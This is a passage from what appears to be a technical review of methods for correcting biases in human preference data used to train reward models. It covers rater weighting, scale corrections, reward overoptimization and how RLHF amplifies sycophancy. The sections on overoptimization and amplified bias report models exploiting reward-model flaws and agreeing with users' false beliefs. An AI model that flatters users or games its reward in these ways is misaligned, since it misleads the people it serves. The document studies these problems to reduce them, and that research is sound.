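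The model also adds the effects of age, ethnicity and politics together, as if being older made the same difference to Conservative and Labour voters. When the researchers checked this using tie rates, combinations of two traits accounted for between 7% and 50% of the variation between groups. The largest departure from the additive pattern was 8.5 points, for a combination of ethnicity and politics in the United Kingdom, where some groups had very few comparisons.

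Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, an update with data through June 2026, reports that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of the variation in individual judgments. Yet some models rank three or four places higher in one country than in the other. Both findings can be true. If 52% of younger people and 48% of older people prefer model A, age explains less than 0.2% of the variation in individual choices, but the two groups have different winners.

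The 1% is a reason to be cautious about census weights, because raters could still differ a lot from non-raters of the same age and education. Prolific also sorted the votes into recurring styles of judging, such as choosing the friendlier answer even when it accomplished less. In the pairs of models compared most often, a model's share of wins differed by 25 to 40 points between styles, far more than between demographic groups. But Prolific infers the style from the ratings themselves, so it can't be used to predict them, and no census records the population shares needed to weight by style. Prolific sells access to raters, so it has an interest in showing that recruited samples are worth paying for.

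### Correcting how each rater uses the scale

Raters also use the same scale differently, so one rater's 60 may be another's 85. If a lenient rater gives a mediocre answer 80 and a strict one gives a good answer 65, a reward model trained on the raw scores learns to score the mediocre answer higher.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this by describing each rater with two numbers. The predicted score from rater $j$ is

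$$\text{score} = \alpha_j \times r + \beta_j$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score for the answer, $\beta_j$ is how generous the rater is, and $\alpha_j$ is how far the rater spreads scores apart. Estimates from a handful of ratings are unreliable, so PEBS pulls both numbers toward the average rater's with the same partial-pooling formula that MRP uses. The reward model itself doesn't change.

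Raj tested how well this predicted held-out scores from 1,394 PRISM participants.

| Correction | Typical error on the 0–100 scale |
|---|---|
| None | 27.1 |
| The same for every rater | 25.5 |
| Separate for each rater, without pooling | 23.7 |
| Separate for each rater, with pooling (PEBS) | 23.3 |

PEBS cut prediction error by 8.6% compared with a single correction for everyone. Learning how generous each rater is cut it by 7.5% on its own. That part of the gain appeared even when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores so that they carried no information about the answers. Predictions were still off by 23 points on average, so differences in scale use explain only a small part of why scores are hard to predict.

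After the correction, the reward model still picked the preferred answer on 68.3% of pairs, because adding a constant to a rater's scores or stretching them can't change which of two answers scores higher. The correction can still matter for methods that use the size of the gap between the scores. On held-out pairs, the Bradley-Terry loss fell by 5.7%, but mainly because of a minority of unusual raters.

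PEBS beats the common correction only when the developer has at least five ratings from a person, and with three it does worse. Demographics can't make up for missing ratings. Of six traits, only gender was clearly related to either number, and it explained under 2% of the differences in generosity. Pooling also made predictions worse for 28% of raters, and it has the strongest effect on those with few ratings, who may come from groups that the data already under-represent.

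PEBS improved predictions with all three reward models that Raj tried on PRISM. On coherence scores from the HelpSteer2 dataset, however, it reduced error by 42% with one base model and increased it by 171% and 110% with two others. That test grouped scores by prompt instead of by rater, so it provides little evidence about correcting people's judgments. Still, the increases show that a developer should check the correction on held-out data before using it.

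### Anchoring vignettes

A rater who gives low scores may be strict, or may really dislike the answers. PEBS treats any lasting difference between raters as a difference in scale use. Survey researchers try to separate scale use from real differences with *anchoring vignettes*, which the political scientist Gary King and colleagues introduced in the early 2000s. Respondents rate their own situation and the same set of short descriptions of other people's situations. In the best-known example, people in China reported having more say in government than people in Mexico did. The Chinese respondents also rated the people in the descriptions more generously, and when the researchers adjusted for this, the order reversed.

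In a rating task, the anchors could be three answers that everyone scores: one poor, one middling and one good. Suppose one rater gives them 40, 65 and 90, and another gives them 10, 30 and 60. If the first rater then scores a new answer 80 and the second scores it 45, both have placed it about halfway between middling and good, even though their scores differ by 35 points.

The method assumes that each rater applies the same standard to the anchors as to everything else, and that all raters see the same quality in each anchor. The second assumption is doubtful for matters of taste. If one rater finds the "good" anchor warm and another finds it gushing, their scores differ because their preferences do, and correcting for that difference would erase a real disagreement. Anchors are safer when they differ in something people can agree on, such as the number of factual mistakes.

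No published study seems to have tested anchoring vignettes on preference data. *Rating the Raters* used a related method. It first used human judgments to place social media comments on a scale of hatefulness, then held those positions fixed and estimated how severe each AI rater was from its judgments of the same comments. The comments work like anchors, but their positions come from human consensus, so an AI rater that departs from that consensus for a good reason looks biased.

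### Estimating which raters to trust

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a way to estimate raters' error rates without knowing any right answers. Their model gives each rater a table of probabilities, such as how often the rater says "harmful" when the truth is "harmless". Fitting it takes repeated rounds:

1. Guess the true label of each item, for instance by majority vote.
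2. Estimate each rater's error rates by comparing the rater's labels with those guesses.
3. Guess the labels again, giving more influence to raters with low error rates.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results settle.

Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time, two others are each right 60% of the time, and answers A and B are equally likely to be correct beforehand. If the first rater picks A and the other two pick B, the odds in favour of A are (0.9/0.1) / (0.6/0.4)² = 4, which is a probability of 80%. The model's answer is therefore A, even though most of the raters picked B.

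A model that weights raters by their estimated reliability requires each item to have one true label and raters to make mistakes independently. Preference data may not meet either condition. If 80% of raters like blunt answers and 20% like gentle ones, the model will tend to treat the second group as unreliable and give their votes less weight. Post-stratification might give the same people more weight because they come from an under-represented group. The two corrections would then work against each other, so before applying them a developer has to decide whether the disagreement is error or a difference in taste.

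Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply the Dawid-Skene model to preference data labelled A, B or tie. They drop pairs that the model classifies as ties and give less weight to pairs on which reliable raters disagree, down to half weight for an even split. They report better results than standard training. They assume each pair has a "latent true preference", though they describe it as a statistical summary and not as an objectively correct answer. They still train toward the one answer that the summary favours.

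*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates during training how likely each vote is to be correct, based on the rater's record and on what the language model being trained currently prefers. If a rater is right 80% of the time and the model gives the rater's choice only a 10% chance of being better, the vote has a 31% chance of being correct, and training pushes the model mostly towards the other answer. The method raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark scored by an AI judge, by up to 7 percentage points. But the model's own preferences affect which votes are treated as mistakes, so if it has already learned to favour long answers, a careful vote for a short one looks like an error.

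Some models estimate how reliable each rater is without assuming a single true label for each pair. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the Bradley-Terry score gap by a competence between −1 and 1 for each rater. A rater at 0 clicks at random, and one at −1 reliably picks the worse option. On 250,249 judgments of which of two faces was older, this model ordered 79.2% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.0% for standard Bradley-Terry. The gain was larger for judgments of which passage was harder to read (69.6% compared with 68.0%).

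The faces dataset left little to correct, because its makers had already removed raters who failed test items. When Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers until they made up 44% of raters, the plain formula did much worse, while the competence model still performed well. In simulations, the competence model's advantage shrank when each rater made few comparisons. The model was tested on judgments of age and reading difficulty, which have right answers, and the researchers leave RLHF to future work. For now, the evidence supports using such models to limit the damage from random clicking more than to settle disputes about taste.

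All of these methods require a record of which rater made each judgment. Pandita and colleagues note that public benchmarks often leave out rater identifiers, so anyone who receives the data later cannot make the corrections. A developer can prevent this by releasing the individual votes with an anonymous code for each rater.

### Errors that no adjustment removes

Adjustments can only work with the judgments people gave. If a platform has no members over 70, weighting can't represent them, and MRP has to estimate their views from those of people in their sixties. If every group of raters favors confident answers, any weighted average of their judgments will too. A rater model makes this worse because it gives more weight to raters who agree with one another, including those who share this preference. And if raters had no option to reject both answers, no adjustment can recover who would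 have done so.

Developers can weight items as well as people. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrote test questions in different writing styles, but some rewrites failed, which could leave too many easy questions. The researchers grouped the questions by difficulty and weighted each group back to its original share. The same approach would help a developer whose pairs include too few medical questions, but it wouldn't help if the pairs included none.

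A developer can test its weights by asking raters a question whose answer it knows for the target population and leaving that question out of the weighting. If 25% of the weighted raters live alone, compared with 15% of the target population, the weights have missed a difference that could affect the judgments. A match would be less informative, because raters may still differ from the population in ways no census records, such as how much they enjoy praise.

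## What training does to the errors that remain

Weighting and scale corrections leave some error behind, and it matters more when a developer trains on the data than when someone only reports it. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), which trains language models against a learned score, says, "A bias is harmless to read and unsafe to optimize against." A pollster whose sample leans two points toward longer answers publishes a figure two points too high, and the error stays that size. Training a model on the same judgments pushes it toward the answers that score highest, including some that score high because of the error.

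### A small bias under strong selection

Suppose a reward model gives each answer the score

$$\text{score} = \text{quality} + 0.3 \times \text{confidence}$$

where confidence is how sure the answer sounds. Across a model's answers, the two are independent, and both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The variance of the score is 1 + 0.3² = 1.09, so confidence accounts for only 8% of it. The score has a correlation of 0.96 with quality, and it picks the better of two random answers 91% of the time. Few developers would worry about a reward model that good.

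When the reward model picks the best of 1,000 answers, the highest score is typically 3.24 standard deviations above average, or 3.38 points. On average, each point of score comes with 1/1.09 = 0.92 of quality and 0.3/1.09 = 0.28 of confidence. The winning answer is therefore about 3.1 standard deviations above average in quality and 0.9 standard deviations above average in confidence.

| Answers to choose from | Quality of the winner | Confidence of the winner |
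|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 0.9 |

Selecting on quality alone would have raised quality by 3.2 standard deviations, so the bias reduces quality very little. If sounding confident is harmless, the developer can ignore the bias. If it is harmful, the selection makes things worse overall only when one standard deviation of confidence does more harm than 3.3 standard deviations of quality do good. Some features could be that harmful, such as false certainty about a drug dose.

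The side effect also matters when a feature is easier to change than quality. A model might learn to make all its answers five standard deviations more confident, for instance by dropping every "probably". That would add 1.5 points to the score, nearly as much as picking the best of ten answers, without improving the answers. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) gives this difference in ease as the reason training exploits a liking for lists, bold text and emojis. It also found that a reward model could become strongly biased toward such formatting even when less than 1% of the data was biased.

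### Why random mistakes do less damage

If raters press the wrong button 10% of the time, regardless of the answers, a pair that should split 73/27 splits about 68/32. The score gap the reward model learns falls from 1.0 to about 0.8. All gaps shrink, but the better answer still scores higher. For closely matched answers, the developer needs about 1.6 times as many votes to detect the difference. If raters share a liking for confidence, more votes only give a more precise estimate of its 0.3 effect.

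Experiments with deliberately corrupted labels mostly agree. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that reward models trained with 25% random label noise scored 0.804 on a benchmark, almost as well as those trained with none. The score fell to 0.757 at 50% noise and to 0.532, about chance, when all the labels were random.

Random labeling mistakes can make a reward model depend more on shortcuts such as answer length. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a growing share of pairs from an Anthropic dataset. With 10% swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, which an ordinary quality check would miss. With half swapped, the labels carried no information about which answer was preferred, yet the model still tended to score longer answers higher. The correlation between score and length was 0.39, up from 0.16 with clean labels.

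Training on tasks with checkable answers may tolerate less noise. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of noise, and measurable drops in performance when 20% to 30% of the data were wrong. Those data were not human judgments, so the result is weak evidence of how many rater mistakes a reward model can tolerate.

### When more optimization makes answers worse

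In the example, quality keeps rising however hard the developer selects. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, proved that this holds when quality and error are independent and normally distributed. Their experiments turned out differently. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human raters, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and optimized against the smaller ones. The large model's score first rose and then fell, which they call *overoptimization*. When they picked the best of $n$ answers, its score followed

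$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the original model would write, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The score peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n$ = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Since independent normal error can't make the score fall, the small reward models must have had some other kind of error, such as errors in scoring answers unlike any in their training data.

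Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in models trained directly on preferred and dispreferred answers, and correcting for length did not fix it.

More comparisons delay the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived how the best achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons $M$ and the permitted KL divergence $K$. It grows roughly as

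$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$$

Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, the data can't support further optimization. Because this limit is logarithmic, additional data have sharply diminishing returns. By this formula, doubling the running example's 20,000 comparisons would raise the achievable gain by about 3%. In tests with up to 300,000 comparisons, again with a large reward model in place of people, the predicted dependence on $M$ fitted the results well.

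### Biases that training has enlarged

Some of the growth in errors happens before optimization begins, when the reward model learns from the data. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one of two answers used jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time. For list-like structure, the figure was 65.5%. The researchers then rewrote answers to add one feature, changing as little else as possible, and had people and models judge the pairs. For jargon and vagueness, reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half the pairs. Across all five features tested, the features correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices.

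These figures come from only 100 pairs per feature, with three human judgments per pair. They don't show how large the models' bonus for jargon is, because even a tiny bonus decides the winner when two answers are otherwise equal. But searching for the highest score still favors answers with jargon, even if the bonus is tiny.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what optimization then does. In the ideal case, training with a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is its score and $\beta$ is how hard the developer optimizes. The relative odds of two kinds of answer therefore change by

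$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times e^{\beta \times \text{score gap}}$$

Suppose that before training, a model agrees with a user's false belief in 20% of its answers, and that agreeing answers score one point higher than corrections. After training, the model agrees 40% of the time with $\beta$ = 1 and 83% of the time with $\beta$ = 3. If the model never agreed before training, it would still never agree afterward.

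Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement above correction. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing responses scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the questions. When they used a reward model to pick the best of several new answers, picking from more answers made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest, where corrections had scored higher. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update fits the first pattern, in which agreement scores higher and optimization increases sycophancy.

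Correcting one bias can create another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty on length. Its answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (word fragments), as intended, but its expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. A developer who measured only length would have missed both changes and considered the correction a success. Neither confidence nor accuracy changed in training without the penalty. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the pressure to score highly moved from length to confidence. Part of the rise in confidence may have a simpler explanation, since a model that has to be brief will cut its hedges first.

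It is also hard to get the size of a correction right. The reward in *Unlocking the Critic* favoured short answers. Training changed the length of the model's answers for reasons unrelated to correctness, shortening them by 35% without a correction and lengthening them by 34% with the strongest one.

### One score for raters who disagree

Majority labels exaggerate a 60/40 preference. With enough raters on each pair, the same kind of answer always wins, and the labels put no limit on how far the reward model can widen the gap between the two scores. Training on individual votes avoids this.

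Even then, optimization can remove the minority's answer. If the original model gives the two answers equally often, training with $\beta$ = 1 reproduces the 60/40 split, but $\beta$ = 5 turns it into 88/12, and always picking the highest-scoring answer gives only the majority's. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that training may hardly change a model that almost always gives one answer. For example, if the original model gives the first answer 99% of the time and 60% of people prefer the second, training with $\beta$ = 1 leaves the first at 98.5%.

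With more than two answers, combining raters can also produce a surprising order. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when every pair is compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry formula ranks answers by their average chance of beating the others. This is equivalent to a voting rule called the *Borda count*. Take three descriptions of Paris, one each about art, romance and food:

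| Share of raters | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Art | Romance | Food |
| 40% | Romance | Food | Art |
| 10% | Art | Food | Romance |

Art beats both romance and food 60/40, for an average win rate of 60%. Romance loses to art but beats food 90/10, for an average of 65%. The reward model gives romance the highest score, so training favours it, even though a majority prefers art to either alternative.

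That result depends on which answers are in the dataset. If two near-copies of the romance description are added, each of which ties 50/50 with the original, art still wins 60% of its comparisons, but the original romance answer now wins 40%, 50%, 50% and 90%, an average of 57.5%. Art now has the higher average, although nobody has changed their mind.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, produced the same reversal with AI-written descriptions of Paris and simulated raters. Their remedy gives an answer less weight the more it resembles others in the dataset. When they used it, adding near-copies hardly changed the scores. They don't know how often near-copies cause problems in real preference data. Developers who generate all their candidate answers with one model have the most reason to check for such problems.

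Comparisons also don't record how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college-advice chatbot asks students whether they want information about a grant for low-income students. If the information is worth 10 points to the 20% who could get the grant and −1 point to the rest, who find it annoying, the average benefit is +1.2. But 80% of the votes go against it, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

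The same happens when raters follow different instructions. Raters judged which answer was more helpful for half of Anthropic's dataset, and which was less harmful for the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on the harmlessness half scored the harmful answer higher 4% of the time, the one trained on the helpfulness half 52%, and the one trained on both 25%.

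### The case for pooling anyway

Many developers would reply that large pooled datasets work well enough, and they have good evidence. In one version of their experiment, Aouad and colleagues drew the labels from the Bradley-Terry formula, so 33.6% of them differed from a perfectly consistent rater's choices. The gain still grew with the amount of data nearly as predicted. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that pooling ranks answers by their average value to people, as long as the differences between raters follow the same pattern for every answer. Raj's correction for individual raters didn't change which answers the reward model preferred. In the example of the confident answers, a reward model with an obvious flaw still achieved 96% of the possible improvement.

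This evidence strongly suggests that developers needn't worry much about scattered mistakes or tastes that differ in no particular direction, but it doesn't cover the most damaging errors. Aouad and colleagues' simulated raters had no bias that the test could reveal, because the same reward model supplied both the labels and the standard of success. The theorem's condition fails for the grant, which a few people value far more than others do. Accuracy on held-out pairs can't reveal a bias that the held-out judgments share. Pooling is a reasonable default for judging which of two programs is clearer, but a poor one for contested questions or for answers that please the reader but harm someone else.

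### Changing what the model learns

A developer can train a reward model or an AI judge to predict what share of raters would choose an answer, rather than which answer wins. Li and colleagues did this with single votes by giving a judge a reward of $1 - (p - y)^2$, where $p$ is the predicted share for answer B and $y$ is 1 if the rater chose B and 0 otherwise. If 60% choose B, predicting 0.6 earns 0.76 on average and predicting 1 earns only 0.60, so the judge does best by predicting the true share. But with Gemma-2-9B, rescaling an untrained judge's probabilities achieved most of the improvement and takes far fewer resources. Rescaling cut the mean squared error from 0.116 to 0.084, compared with 0.076 for the trained judge. Li and colleagues did not train a chatbot with either judge.

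Siththaranjan and colleagues predict a range of scores for each answer, so that an answer some raters love and others find dangerous gets a wide range. They rank answers by the bottom of the range. Ranking this way cut the preference for harmful answers from 25% to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. On political questions, this cautious rule could favour bland answers that nobody hates.

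*Noise-robust losses* try to undo rater mistakes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one for training directly on preferences. If raters flip a share $\varepsilon$ of labels, the loss for each pair is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon) \times L(\text{label as recorded}) - \varepsilon \times L(\text{label reversed})}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

If 10% of preference labels are flipped, the correction gives the recorded label a weight of 1.125 and the reversed label a weight of −0.125, which cancels the effect of the flips on average. This correction assumes that every pair is equally likely to be flipped, but people make more mistakes on hard pairs. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore estimates a separate flip rate for each pair.

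Deciding what counts as a flip is harder. The guide puts the usual rate at 5% to 20%, while *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39% for Anthropic's dataset, a figure that probably includes a lot of honest disagreement. A loss of this kind may treat a minority's honest taste as a mistake, as may filtering out inconsistent raters or weighting raters by estimated reliability.

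Limiting optimization is the simplest remedy. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked much like stopping training early, and Aouad and colleagues' formula suggests allowing more optimization only as the amount of data grows. In the confidence example, though, choosing from 10 answers instead of 1,000 halves both the side effect and the gain in quality. Limits help mainly when quality would otherwise start to fall.

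Rescaling the scores can act as a hidden limit on optimization, because halving every score gap has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Raj reports a small test in which training collapsed on uncorrected scores but not on scores corrected for individual raters. The correction may have worked partly by weakening the optimization.

### Checking the trained model with new judgments

None of these remedies shows whether the trained model has improved. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no test on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful bias correction from one that moved the bias elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. This is because the trained model writes different answers from those in the test. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed reported enough evidence to tell the two apart. *ECHO* (2026) found that, across its training runs, an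 outside judge tended to give lower ratings to models that ranked held-out pairs more accurately (a correlation of −0.78). Some of those models had collapsed into a tiny vocabulary but still ranked pairs accurately.

The developer therefore has to collect new judgments on what the trained model writes. If 1,000 people each compare one answer from the old model with one from the new, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. New raters may also prefer confident answers, as the old ones did, so the developer needs some measurements that don't depend on anyone's preferences. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, regardless of which one the correction was meant to fix. Checking facts is slower, but asking each version 200 factual questions would usually be enough to detect a drop as large as the one from 56% to 41%.

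If the developer uses these checks to choose among twenty versions, luck will inflate the winner's result, as it does when a developer picks the best of several private variants on a leaderboard. A separate group of raters should therefore judge the winner again.
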